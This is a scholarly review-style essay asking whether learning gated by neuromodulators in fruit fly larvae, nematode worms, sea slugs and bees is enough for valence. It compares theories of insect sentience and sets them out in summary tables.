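Weber, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila*, tested which of these last four can stand in for a punishment. They used light to activate one type of neuron while larvae smelled an odour, and gave the larvae a second odour in the dark. Activating f1 or g1 alone made larvae prefer the second odour, but activating d1 did not. The result for c1 was borderline, since these larvae differed from only one of the two control groups.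 Qi, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A pair of dopaminergic neurons DAN-c1 mediate Drosophila larval aversive olfactory learning*, found that larvae learned to avoid an odour when c1 was activated with heat, but not with light.

This seems to conflict with Toshima and colleagues' finding that neither f1 nor g1 alone taught larvae to avoid an odour. The design of the tests may explain the difference. In Toshima's tests, larvae did learn to approach an odour that came at a separate time from the activation. In Weber's test with two odours, a larva that had learned only that the second odour was safe would score the same as one that had learned to avoid the first.

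Weber and colleagues killed each of the four neurons in turn and, surprisingly, the larvae still learned that an odour came with strong salt. Killing f1 and g1 together weakened this memory after one round of training but not after three. It didn't affect learning about bitter quinine. Silencing g1 only during training caused a small deficit, so larvae that grow up without it may partly compensate.

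It is also hard to find a neuron whose firing simply means "bad". Strong salt excited c1, d1 and g1 but not f1, although activating f1 teaches avoidance. f1 may have more to do with injury, because stimulating neurons that detect harmful stimuli excites it. Fructose, which larvae like, also excited c1. If valence is the teaching signal, even in this tiny brain it is a pattern across several neurons.

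The recordings also suggest that each channel receives information about both reward and punishment. Strong salt reduced the activity of the reward neurons, and fructose reduced the activity of f1. The mixed version of Bennett's model needs inputs like these to compute errors in single neurons. But the larvae had no cue to predict what they would taste, so the recordings can't show whether the neurons subtract a prediction.

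Larvae can also learn about their own actions, and this seems to depend mainly on neurons outside the brain. *High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of Drosophila larvae* reports that larvae changed which way they tended to bend after bends to one side repeatedly activated a large set of dopamine and serotonin neurons. Those in the nerve cord, the insect's rough equivalent of a spinal cord, were critical. Activating most of the dopamine neurons without the serotonin ones had no effect.

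### A worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *C. elegans* has eight neurons that make dopamine. Muralidhara and Hardege (2025), in *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*, review experiments on mutants that are short of it. In one experiment, worms found food in the same arm of a T-shaped maze on five trials, then had five more trials without food. Normal worms tended to go back to that arm. The mutants behaved normally while the food was there but chose that arm less often afterwards. In another experiment, normal worms that went hungry while smelling isoamyl alcohol, an odour they like, came to like it less. The mutants learned this poorly unless given dopamine.

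So worms need dopamine to learn well, but it may not be a teaching signal. Like the dopamine dabbed on bees, dopamine supplied from outside presumably acts for as long as the treatment lasts, not in a burst at the right moment. It might only keep the neurons able to learn. Alternatively, the worm's dopamine neurons, which have a dopamine transporter, might absorb it and release it when something happens. Experiments with mutants can't distinguish these possibilities.

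Serotonin is a better candidate. *C. elegans* is attracted to the smell of the harmful bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* until the bacterium infects it. *Neurotransmitter signaling in molecular and behavioral immune responses to pathogens* describes how exposure to harmful bacteria raises serotonin in a pair of sensory neurons, and suggests that this rise may itself act as the punishment in learning. Worms that can't make serotonin are worse at learning to avoid the smell. *Deorphanization of novel biogenic amine-gated ion channels identifies a new serotonin receptor* traces part of the effect to one type of neuron, RIA. Worms without one serotonin receptor learned poorly, and putting it back in RIA neurons restored their learning.

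However, dopamine matters for learning about both good and bad outcomes, according to *Neural mechanisms of dopamine function in learning and memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, and *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions through biogenic amine-mediated modulation* notes that worms without serotonin are worse at learning both attraction and avoidance. The worm could still have separate channels for good and bad outcomes that use the same chemical, as flies do. Studying the mutants wouldn't reveal these channels, because a mutation affects the chemical in every neuron that makes it.

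The best evidence for a prediction error in worms is an experiment on blocking. In *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans*, Merritt, Melkis and colleagues (2019) starved worms for an hour with a salt they normally approach, then for a second hour with both the salt and benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds. If worms learn from prediction errors, the salt should have blocked learning about the benzaldehyde. The worms did learn less about benzaldehyde than worms that had not first been trained on the salt alone, but the blocking was only partial.

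Two further results suggest that a prediction error wasn't responsible. First, blocking also occurred in mutants that showed no sign of learning about the salt, and so should have had no prediction. The mutants may have learned about the salt without showing it, which would weaken this result. Second, when a worm learns about benzaldehyde, a protein called EGL-4 moves into the nucleus of the neuron that smells it, and this happened in the blocked worms too. The blocked worms seem to have stored the memory but failed to use it. Blocking in other animals could have the same cause, so blocking is weaker evidence of an error signal than it looks.

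The worm does show behavior that may reflect a lasting state. Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, put worms on a patch of food and applied an alternating current. At 30 volts, the worms moved two to three times as fast and left the food. They kept up this speed for about a minute and a half after a five-second shock, so the current wasn't simply driving their muscles. At 75 volts, most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up when it ended. After 45 seconds at this voltage, they moved fast for more than two minutes.

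Tee and colleagues think the response may be a form of emotion akin to fear, because it lasts, grows with the strength of the shock and overrides the worms' usual response to food. The evidence that it lasts is good, but the evidence for negative valence is weaker. A worm that runs through food without slowing down may not be fleeing from anything, and the worms showed no preferred direction. The response also doesn't always grow with the strength of the shock, since a minute at 75 volts produced no running. Testing whether worms learn to avoid an odour that comes with the shock would help show whether the response has negative valence.

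The chemistry of this response is a problem for theories that build moods out of teaching signals. Mutants with low dopamine, serotonin or octopamine fled almost normally. What changed the duration was a mutation that disrupts neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons use as signals, and in those worms the running went on much longer. The worm's most mood-like state therefore seems to depend little on the chemicals it needs for learning. (The dopamine mutants still make some dopamine, so it could have a minor role.)

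An animal can learn from bad outcomes without a central brain. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that the box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* learned within minutes to avoid obstacles it had bumped into. The team also removed one of the animal's visual centres, each of which has about 1,000 neurons. They showed the isolated centre moving grey bars and gave it weak electric pulses in place of collisions, and it began to produce the signals that make a jellyfish dodge an obstacle. The experiment didn't identify a neuromodulator, so it is unclear whether jellyfish learn by a gated rule.

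### A sea slug, and two of its neurons

The sea slug *Aplysia* has about 20,000 neurons, many more than the worm, but some are a millimetre across (Zhao, Wang and Martin, 2009, *Preparation of Aplysia Sensory-motor Neuronal Cell Cultures*). Researchers can remove particular neurons and reconnect them in a dish.

When something touches the slug's siphon, a spout for expelling water, the slug pulls in its gill. It does so more strongly if earlier touches came just before a shock to the tail. The lesson can be quite specific. Eric Kandel's review *The molecular biology of memory* describes training in which the shock followed a touch to one of two places, and only the response to that touch grew. The review explains the learning partly by changes inside the sensory neuron:

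1. The touch makes the sensory neuron fire, and calcium flows into it.
2. The shock causes other neurons to release serotonin onto the sensory neuron, which makes it produce cyclic AMP.
3. If calcium has just entered, the neuron makes more cyclic AMP than serotonin alone would produce. It then releases more transmitter onto the motor neuron the next time it fires.

The synapse gets stronger here, whereas in the fly a shock weakens synapses onto neurons that promote approach. Both changes make the animal more defensive, because the synapses connect to neurons with opposite effects.

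In land snails, a single neuron may be able to supply the serotonin signal. *Impairment of the serotonergic neurons underlying reinforcement elicits extinction* describes experiments in which making one serotonin cell fire along with a test input strengthened the responses of neurons that control withdrawal. These experiments resemble Hammer's on the bee neuron VUMmx1, except that the cell's firing stood in for punishment instead of sugar.

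*Aplysia* also seems to have a channel for good outcomes. In *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning*, researchers removed the clusters of neurons that control feeding from the animal and stimulated a dopamine-rich nerve whenever those neurons produced the activity pattern for taking in food. The pattern's frequency rose by a median of 0.27 per minute, compared with 0.10 in preparations that got the same stimulation regardless of their activity.

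Bao, Kandel and Hawkins (1998) studied the smallest system in *Involvement of presynaptic and postsynaptic mechanisms in a cellular analog*. It consisted of sensory and motor neurons in cell culture, without the gill or tail. Serotonin strengthened the synapse between the neurons more if it arrived together with activity in the sensory neuron. *Role of p90 ribosomal S6 kinase in long-term synaptic facilitation* describes such cultures with just one neuron of each kind.

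The extra strengthening also depended on the motor neuron. It was much smaller when Bao and colleagues held that neuron at a more negative voltage during training or injected it with a calcium-binding substance. So the synapse at least partly follows a three-factor rule, even though Webb names the gated rule after Kandel's work on the same animal.

### The two-neuron dilemma

Two neurons and some serotonin therefore meet the learning-based criteria for valence that flies and locusts raised earlier, including the stricter one that requires activity in the receiving neuron. Anyone who relies on such a criterion faces a dilemma:

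- If the learning rule is enough for valence, the two neurons are in a good or bad state whenever serotonin reaches them at the right moment.
- If that is absurd, the learning rule is not enough, and finding it in a bee or a worm doesn't show that the animal has valence.

Requiring a prediction error raises the minimum size only slightly. Bennett's simple model needs only four neurons to compute errors, or five if we count one for the cue. A sixth neuron whose activity faded slowly could keep a running average of the errors. Someone who can't believe that two neurons in a dish are suffering is unlikely to believe it of six.

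Some people will accept that the dish has valence. They can argue that our intuitions about two neurons count for little, since nobody has experienced being two neurons. They can also ask where else to draw the line. If a fly with 140,000 neurons has valence, it would be odd for a larva with 12,000 to lack it, and it is hard to see why a worm's 302 would be too few. Valence in the dish might also be so slight that it hardly matters morally.

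The argument from small steps is weakest at the last step, from the worm to neurons in a dish, because much more changes than the number of neurons. The worm has a body that starvation and infection can damage, and its own neurons release serotonin when it is ill. In the dish, the experimenter supplies the serotonin, and nothing good or bad has happened for it to signal.

It is also unclear whether the dish's state is good or bad. In the slug, the signal is bad because it comes from a shock and strengthens a withdrawal. Neither the synapse nor the serotonin alone determines this, since worms also need serotonin to learn attraction. One could say that the neurons' history determines whether the state is good or bad, because they would have pulled in a gill if they had stayed in the slug. But then valence depends on more than the learning rule, which people who attribute valence to the dish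 set out to deny.

Others hold that a signal can be good or bad only for a whole animal that acts on it, which fits the definition of functional valence. Berg could apply this view to the two neurons, and to the fly brain outside its body, and still keep his claim about simple programs. Baciadonna and colleagues point out that conditioned slugs also release ink, crawl away and eat less, much like frightened mammals, but they don't count these defensive responses alone as evidence of emotion. They look for a wider set of features, such as persistence and effects that carry over to other situations.

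A person under a paralysing drug can be in pain without being able to do anything about it. The demand for action must therefore be that the system is organised to use the signal, whether or not it can do so at the moment. This makes the slug's isolated feeding neurons a borderline case, because they have no mouth but still produced more of the activity that brought the reward.

An engineer could also connect the sensory neuron in the dish to a light detector and the motor neuron to the steering of a small cart, and arrange for serotonin to reach the neurons whenever the cart hits a wall. If lights marked the walls, the cart would learn to turn away from them, with only two neurons controlling it. A defender of the whole-animal view can accept that this cart has a minimal functional valence, or can require that the outcomes matter to the system itself, as food matters to a worm that will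 otherwise starve. The stricter requirement is more plausible for felt valence, but it makes valence depend mostly on the body and its needs, and little on the learning rule.

The learning rule alone is probably not enough, even for functional valence, because the neurons in the dish follow the rule but neither seek nor avoid anything. The worm does both with 302 neurons, and changes what it seeks after good and bad outcomes, so functional valence probably needs no more neurons than that. The worm does this even though there is no clear evidence that it computes a prediction error or uses separate chemicals for good and bad.

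| System | Neurons | Neuromodulator gates learning | Separate good and bad channels | Prediction error | Lasting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | Just under 1 million | Yes | Probably | Mixed evidence from blocking | Yes, but perhaps only appetite |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes in PPM3; disputed in PAM and PPL1 | Yes, after long vibration |
| *Aplysia* | 20,000 | Yes | Probably | Apparent blocking only | Possibly, after fear conditioning |
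| Fruit fly larva | 12,000 | Yes | Yes, with some overlap | Plausible from wiring and models | Unclear |
| Box jellyfish | About 1,000 per visual centre | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Probably | No clear split by chemical | Doubtful | Yes, after shock |
| Culture of *Aplysia* neurons | 2 | Yes, but the experimenter supplies it | No | No | No behaviour to shift |

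## Does insect evidence reveal the minimum architecture for valence?

If a honeybee has valence, then the parts of a honeybee, connected as they are, are enough for valence. A bee has just under a million neurons and no cerebral cortex, so valence would require no more neurons than that and no cortex. This upper bound on the minimum architecture is important because it would refute every theory on which only mammals can be in good or bad states.

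Even if an intact bee has valence, that doesn't show that any one part of the bee is enough for it. The bee has four candidate parts: gated learning, a body with needs, a model of where that body is, and a way to compare unlike goods. These can occur in 15 combinations, counting each one alone, and studying an intact bee tests only the combination of all four. Anyone who claims that gated learning is the part that matters therefore needs a reason beyond the evidence from intact bees.

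Finding valence in a smaller animal would lower the upper bound on the minimum architecture, but smaller systems show fewer signs of it. Bees show something like optimism, while two neurons in a dish show only the learning rule. The animals with the most convincing signs of valence therefore have too many parts to reveal the minimum.

"Minimum" also has two possible meanings: the smallest system that has valence, or the features that all systems with valence share. Suppose gated learning is enough for valence when combined with either a body model or a way to compare goods, but not on its own. Both combinations would then be minimal systems, but gated learning would be the only feature they share.

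### Signs and constituents

Gated learning could be a sign that valence is present, or a constituent, meaning part of what valence is. It could also be an effect of valence, or merely tend to occur in the same animals. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, similarly distinguish an observable response from the internal state behind it, from positive or negative evaluation, and from conscious feeling. Evidence for one of these does not automatically support the next.

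Learned helplessness shows that a behavioral sign of negative valence can occur without the state itself. Animals that get shocks they can't escape often stop trying, even when escape becomes possible. In a person, this would look like despair. Chittka and colleagues point out that experimenters have produced the same change in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords. They add that antidepressants relieve helplessness in some intact insects and probably wouldn't in headless ones. If so, helplessness that responds to antidepressants is better evidence of negative valence than helplessness alone.

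Researchers can remove a part or study it in isolation, and each result has more than one reading.

| Experiment | The signs disappear | The signs remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or silence the part | The animal needs the part, either for valence or only for showing it | Valence doesn't need the part, unless another part has taken over |
| Isolate the part | The part lacks something that valence needs, or only the means to show it | The part is enough for the signs, and perhaps for valence |

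Flies without mushroom bodies still have preferences, which belongs in the top right-hand cell. The headless cockroach belongs in the bottom right.

Researchers can narrow these readings by using several signs of valence that could mislead for different reasons. If silencing one set of neurons stops a fly from choosing a place, those neurons may only control steering. If it also stops the fly from accepting sugar, learning from sugar and tolerating heat to reach sugar, a steering fault is unlikely to explain the results. The neurons would then be good candidates for a constituent of functional valence.

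Felt valence requires a further step. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, asks whether valence and consciousness are one trait or two. Natural selection may have favoured valence because it guides behaviour, and consciousness may be a by-product. If they are two traits, each has its own minimum architecture, and experiments on what insects seek and avoid directly test only valence. Most of the accounts below are theories of consciousness or sentience (the capacity for felt states), so they propose what an animal needs beyond gated learning for its good and bad states to be felt.

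### A body moving through its surroundings

In 2016 Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have subjective experience. They started from Bjorn Merker's theory that consciousness in vertebrates depends on structures beneath the cortex, and argued that insect brains contain structures that perform the same function. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) describes that function more abstractly.

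A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home, and avoid predators. Klein and Barron divide this problem into three steps:

1. Use the senses, the state of the body and stored values to estimate what each possible action would bring.
2. Pick one action.
3. Update the stored values after the outcome.

They place consciousness in the first step and learning in the third, which their theory does not cover. The gated rule therefore matters because it supplies the stored values, but the change in a synapse is not itself the experience.

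The estimates in the first step are lists rather than single numbers because combining values with fixed weights can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a colony can use nectar only together with an equal amount of pollen. One patch offers 10 units of nectar and no pollen, another offers 10 of pollen and no nectar, and a third offers 4 of each. Only the third is useful. But if the bee gives nectar and pollen fixed weights that add up to 1, the third patch always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. No fixed weights make the bee choose the third patch, so it has to keep the two values separate until it decides.

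Klein and Barron assign the first step in insects to the mushroom bodies and the central complex working together. When a fly turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes. Its brain predicts this motion from a copy of the turning command and cancels it. The central complex also keeps track of the fly's heading, even when the landmark it was using temporarily disappears. As a result, the insect represents the world from its own position, though it need not represent itself as a self. The mushroom bodies add what the insect has learned about each object, and hunger changes how attractive food is. The steering system therefore receives information about both the direction of things and whether they are good or bad for the insect at that moment.

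On this view, flies and bees qualify and *C. elegans* does not. The worm's drives inhibit one another in parallel, and Klein and Barron see no common framework in which the worm compares them. An animal also needs little correction for its own movement to follow a smell, but it needs that correction to use eyes that form images.

Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in certain structures is sufficient for consciousness, and then ask what those structures compute. They compare this with Thomas Hunt Morgan's work on chromosomes, which explained why some genes are inherited together before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it gives sceptics no reason to conclude that insects feel anything. The theory is also hard to refute at present. Klein and Barron exclude slime moulds and room-cleaning robots because they probably don't solve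 the problem in the right way, but they describe the right way only as a function that nobody has identified yet.

Another worry, specific to valence, is that a state doesn't seem to need a spatial direction to be bad. A seasick person feels awful, but the awfulness isn't in any direction. Klein and Barron could answer that only creatures that can locate things around them can be seasick at all, but that assumes the claim in dispute.

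Researchers could test this by silencing the heading neurons in a bee's central complex and then observing reactions that need no steering. If the bee still moved its tongue in response to sugar, accepted salt water when dehydrated, and interpreted an unclear odour according to its mood, functional valence would not need the model of the moving body. Klein and Barron could reply that the feeling had gone and only the reactions remained. It would be harder for them to explain a person who had lost the corresponding structures beneath the cortex and still reported experiences.

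### Open-ended learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka also treat learning as central, but they require a much more demanding kind, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can learn the value of a new combination of features or a new series of actions, and can then build further learning on what it has learned. The possible combinations soon become too numerous for any inborn list. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,023 combinations, and 20 give more than a million.

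*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) summarises Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal that this kind of learning is a marker of minimal consciousness. It combines several senses, short-term and long-term memory, valence and agency. Ginsburg and Jablonka find it in all vertebrates, some arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses.

Bees are good candidates, since they learn colours, patterns, scents and places and combine them on long foraging trips. Flies pass at least part of the test, because an odour can gain value for them by predicting another odour that predicts a reward. The worm probably fails, because it learns about single salts and smells, and nothing yet suggests that it can build on what it has learned without limit.

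The proposal is circular as an answer to what valence requires, because valence is already one of the capacities that open-ended learning combines. It is not circular if it concerns felt valence. In that case, functional valence is one of the combined capacities, and the others make it felt.

But the proposal gives a marker of consciousness, so although an animal that learns in this way may well be conscious, failing to learn this way doesn't rule consciousness out. A person with severe amnesia can be in pain while learning very little. Mikhalevich objects instead that Ginsburg and Jablonka present the growth of consciousness as a series of major evolutionary transitions, each of them adaptive. To Mikhalevich, this repeats an old habit of treating evolution as a climb towards human minds. That is a fair criticism of their history, but the marker could be useful even if the history is wrong.

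Requiring open-ended learning may also be too strict. Fitch and colleagues report that others in the debate cite experiments on people by Skora and colleagues, which suggest that even fairly limited learning needs consciousness. If that holds for animals, they can be conscious without open-ended learning. Macri and Giurfa (2026), in *From insect cognition to sentience*, consider a less demanding indicator, trace conditioning, in which the cue ends before the outcome begins. Flies can learn this way, as the experiments with a gap between odour and shock showed.

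The strongest evidence against Ginsburg and Jablonka's view would be open-ended learning without awareness in people. An experimenter could flash new combinations of shapes too briefly for anyone to see them consciously and follow some of them with a reward. If people learned the combinations, built further learning on them and revised what they had learned when the rewards changed, all without awareness, then open-ended learning would not be a sign of consciousness even in humans.

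### Sugar at the price of heat

Jonathan Birch looks for markers that each raise the probability of sentience a little. He leaves the theory for later instead of adding an ingredient to gated learning. A prominent marker is the motivational trade-off, in which an animal weighs one motive against another when deciding what to do.

*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reviews the main experiments. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between feeders, some of them on an unpleasantly hot surface. When all the feeders held equally strong sugar, the bees nearly always chose a cool one. When the hot feeders held much stronger sugar, most bees put up with the heat. When the difference in sugar was smaller, the bees divided between hot and cool feeders. They chose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar,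 so they must have relied on memory. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the bees landed in the same pattern even though the feeders were empty.

Hermit crabs do something similar with their shells. A crab that gets a small electric shock inside its shell may leave, but it takes a higher voltage to drive it out of a good shell, or out of any shell when the water smells of a predator.

The worm *C. elegans* makes trade-offs too, which complicates using them as evidence of valence. It will cross a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose to reach a smell that usually means food. It crosses more readily when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it hasn't eaten for a few hours. In some cases the decision takes three neurons, two sensory neurons and one that adds up their signals. Brown and Birch find no sign in this circuit that the worm represents food, the barrier or itself.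 They conclude that the mechanism matters more than the behaviour, though they don't treat their finding as proof that worms feel nothing.

They list seven possible mechanisms, and two of them bear directly on the error-based account of valence. In one, felt rewards shape an animal's habits over time, and in the other an unconscious reward signal does so in the same way. A bee that lands on the hot feeder because of what it learned yesterday could be using either. Berg would deny that these are two mechanisms, since for him the signal that drives learning *is* the feeling. Anyone who thinks the second is possible has rejected the simplest version of the error-based account as a theory of felt valence.

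Brown and Birch hold that a trade-off is stronger evidence of sentience when it draws on several senses, memory and a representation of things at a distance, and when it interacts with attention. In their view, the bee's trade-offs have some of these features and the worm's have none, so the bee's are some evidence of sentience, though far from conclusive. They don't assess flies. Flies have endured shocks to reach an odour linked to dopamine, which looks like a trade-off, but nobody has shown that they weighed the shocks against the odour.

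Björn Brembs, a neurogeneticist, thinks the worm gives reason to be wary of the whole method. In *What does sentience mean at the neural level?* (2026), he notes that a single inhibitory synapse accounts for one of the worm's trade-offs. He finds a similar case in flies. As a male courts, dopamine builds up and progressively suppresses the neurons that detect threats. He carries on past danger because he responds to it less, though he appears to have weighed sex against safety. Brembs expects neurobiologists to find more cases like this, and thinks the behaviour behind any criterion could turn out to have a similarly simple explanation.

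This goes a little too far. If an animal does weigh two things, its neurons must do the weighing, and a description of those neurons will always sound less impressive than the word "decision". Finding the circuit is therefore consistent with weighing, but it shows that a simple circuit can do some kinds of weighing, so the argument has to depend mostly on the extra features on Brown and Birch's list.

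They also suggest how to tell some of the mechanisms apart. If heat captures a bee's attention when she feels it, she should need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose one from memory. If she needed the same amount in both cases, the result would not support that mechanism. The marker as a whole would lose its value if people could make trade-offs just as well without consciousness. Brown and Birch know of no one who has tested this, partly because there is no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious feelings of good and bad.

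Birch wants policymakers to stop waiting for an answer. His *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) replaces the question of whether an animal is sentient with whether it is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. In his view, people who deal with a candidate should at least consider precautions. These categories guide decisions under uncertainty but don't establish what valence requires.

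### One evaluation with many uses

In the toy fly with four Kenyon cells, the value of an odour only determined whether the fly turned towards it or away from it. A person's dislike of a food affects what they order, how much they'll pay to avoid it, what they notice on a menu and what they expect of similar dishes. Perhaps valence requires an evaluation that many processes can use.

*The value of consciousness* (2025) proposes that feelings evolved as indicators of how good or bad conditions are for the animal, and that many other functions then came to use this information, including categorising things, learning from the results of actions, and making trade-offs. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, similarly treat valence as a common currency for decisions, and expect animals to differ in how finely they evaluate.

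The idea of a currency goes back to Michel Cabanac's experiments on rats. In one, thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The amount they drank rose smoothly with the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness. From these two effects, Cabanac and a colleague could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Cabanac concluded that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rat carried on as long as the total felt good.

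If a common currency only has to combine attractive and repellent signals, even the worm has one, because a single neuron adds them up. The criterion must therefore also require that the same evaluation guide many kinds of behaviour, and there is little evidence of this in the worm. If one evaluation guided all of a fly's behaviour, a set of dopamine neurons with a positive effect in one test should have a positive effect in others, but tests of some 50 lines of flies found no such consistency. However, those neurons may not be where a fly's overall evaluation takes place. The evidence is stronger in bees, because an unexpected droplet of sugar solution affects their behaviour in two kinds of test, although both involve food.

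People who are otherwise sympathetic to insects raise two objections. Klein and Barron deny that a brain should turn every value into a single number, for the reason shown by the nectar and pollen example. Simon Brown, in an earlier commentary on crabs and their relatives, doubts that even human feelings have a common currency. Pain takes up attention and pushes other needs out of mind. Someone who has just stubbed a toe isn't comparing the pain with the importance of an appointment, and is probably worse at comparing anything until the pain fades. If that is typical, strong feelings make trade-offs harder.

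The two objections leave a looser version of the idea standing, in which several processes share an evaluation that need not be a single number. The strict version has a clear test in exchange rates. Suppose bees accept 2°C more heat for every 10 percentage points of extra sugar, and 6°C more heat to avoid a certain dose of quinine. On a single scale, avoiding that dose is worth 30 points of sugar. If bees offered quinine and sugar directly would give up only 10 points, then heat, sugar and quinine don't share a scale. (The arithmetic assumes that each point of sugar and each degree of heat counts equally, which holds at best over a small range.)

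The looser version also makes predictions. If the tongue movements that anandamide increases in bees reflect an evaluation that bees use for many purposes, bees given anandamide should also tolerate more heat to get sugar.

### The cost of feeling, and the missing network

Shelley Adamo, who studies insect physiology and behaviour, doubts that insects feel pain and gave her reasons in papers published in 2016 and 2019. One reason concerns energy. Nervous tissue uses a lot of it, and natural selection keeps insect brains small. An insect that pulls away from damage and learns to avoid its source already gets most of the benefits of pain, so extra circuitry for *feeling* the damage would have to bring a further benefit that justified the energy it used. Her other reason is that human pain involves a coordinated network of brain regions that exchange signals about sensation, emotion and decisions,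 and she finds nothing comparable in insects.

The economic argument depends on how many resources feeling requires, which nobody knows. Mikhalevich points out that we don't yet have the independent evidence needed to support the claim that consciousness is resource-intensive. In "Sentience Bargain," Alonso and Schuck-Paim also treat feeling as a trait with benefits and drawbacks, and they identify three kinds of limit on it: energy, brain architecture and development. Applying the idea to a bee would require knowing how many additional neurons feeling takes. If feeling is simply what a certain kind of evaluation is like for the animal that does it, then it takes no neurons beyond those that do the evaluating.

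Chittka and colleagues apply the economic argument to humans. Scientists commonly explain human consciousness by its benefits, saying that emotions help us learn and avoid danger and that attention helps us survive. If insects get the same benefits without consciousness, those explanations fail for humans too. Chittka and colleagues also think that the many kinds of evidence from insects, including work on attention, prediction and sleep, together make some form of subjective experience increasingly probable. But their argument about benefits does not rule out that consciousness is a by-product of something else, as Mikhalevich allows. In that case it would need no benefits of its own, and insects could lack it without making human consciousness harder to explain.

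Adamo's anatomical point is easier to investigate. The larva's brain has a great deal of feedback, but that isn't the same as coordination across the whole brain. A better test would be to record from an insect's injury-sensing pathways, mushroom bodies and central complex at the same time. If an injury set off lasting activity that linked all three, and breaking the link abolished wound care, learning and changes in mood but left the withdrawal reflex intact, the insect would have the kind of network Adamo is looking for. If each region reacted separately, her case would be stronger.

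Both of her arguments are about pain, so they don't rule out all valence. An insect without pain might still enjoy sugar.

### A brain that predicts its own activity

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, offer the most specific argument that flies feel nothing. It has four steps:

1. To experience a stimulus, a brain must be aware of its own processing of that stimulus.
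2. That awareness depends on forward models, circuits that predict what the brain's sensory processing will do next, arranged in a hierarchy.
3. Such models need a particular kind of wiring between stages of processing.
4. The fruit fly's brain lacks that wiring for signals of injury, so the fly can't feel pain.

They extend the conclusion to insects with similar brains, which probably includes bees, and their reasoning would also exclude the worm. They don't claim to have proved the conclusion. They are arguing against people who say there's enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis, the default assumption that insects have no experiences.

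Someone who started from the opposite default could use the same gaps in the evidence to conclude that insect feeling hasn't been ruled out. Key and colleagues support their default with human evidence, mainly from patients who lost sensations after damage to the cortex and from surgeons who stimulated the cortex of awake patients. They use the cortex as a guide to the computations that feeling requires, without claiming that every animal needs one. But when damage to a brain region abolishes a feeling, it may not show which of the region's many computations mattered, and Klein and Barron cite other human evidence that points to structures beneath the cortex.

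Critics have most reason to resist the first step. Pain might just be the processing of an injury signal in the right way, with no second circuit monitoring the first. Key and colleagues say that all pains are felt, which is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a separate prediction makes them felt.

Insects have forward models of some kind. A fly predicts how its own turn will move the scene, and some dragonfly neurons become more sensitive at the spot where a moving target is about to be. These circuits predict the world or the effects of movement, but Key and colleagues require predictions about the brain's own processing. An experiment by Clint Perry and Barron comes closer to showing these. They gave honeybees visual choices of varying difficulty, with sugar for a right answer and quinine for a wrong one, and let them leave without choosing. The bees left more often when the choice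 was hard, which improved their success rate, and they did the same in a new task. They may have monitored their own uncertainty or learned which displays tend to end in quinine.

Chittka and colleagues describe a stronger test of the claim. A person hears the tones CCCA several times and then CCCC. The last C matches the tones before it but breaks the larger pattern. In humans, the brain's response to such a break accompanies conscious awareness, whereas the response to a single odd tone also occurs in unconscious people. Researchers have tested flies only with the simpler kind of surprise. If a fly's central brain responded to the broken pattern, the fly would be making at least one kind of layered prediction that accompanies awareness in humans. That result alone wouldn't refute Key and colleagues, but finding the wiring they say is missing would.

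Nicholas Humphrey is more restrictive still. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), he argues that sentience evolved late, and according to Fitch and colleagues he limits it to mammals and birds. He compares other animals to people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can still respond to what is there. Humphrey worked with a monkey, Helen, who had lost her visual cortex but still used vision to guide much of her behaviour. Chittka and his co-authors accept that many animals may rely on non-conscious vision in the same way.

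Blindsight shows that skilled behaviour doesn't guarantee experience. But people with blindsight lack only visual experience, which isn't good or bad in itself, and still have many other kinds. A closer parallel for valence would be a person who avoided burns, nursed wounds and gave up rewards to escape normally painful stimuli while sincerely reporting that nothing hurt. Researchers could test whether insects can bet on the accuracy of their own choices, which people with normal sight do better than people with blindsight. A bee that staked more sugar on the choices it was about to get right would be hard to reconcile with Humphrey's view.

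### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | What felt valence needs, or what indicates it | Flies | Bees | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Barron | A model of the moving body, joined to values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Open-ended learning | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Brown and Birch | Trade-offs with the right features | Not assessed | Some evidence | No evidence from trade-offs |
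| Shared evaluation | One evaluation with many uses | Doubtful | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Adamo | A coordinated network (for pain) | No | No | No, by the same reasoning |
| Key and colleagues | Layered predictions of the brain's own processing | No | Probably not | No, by the same reasoning |
| Humphrey | A late development in warm-blooded animals | No | No | No |

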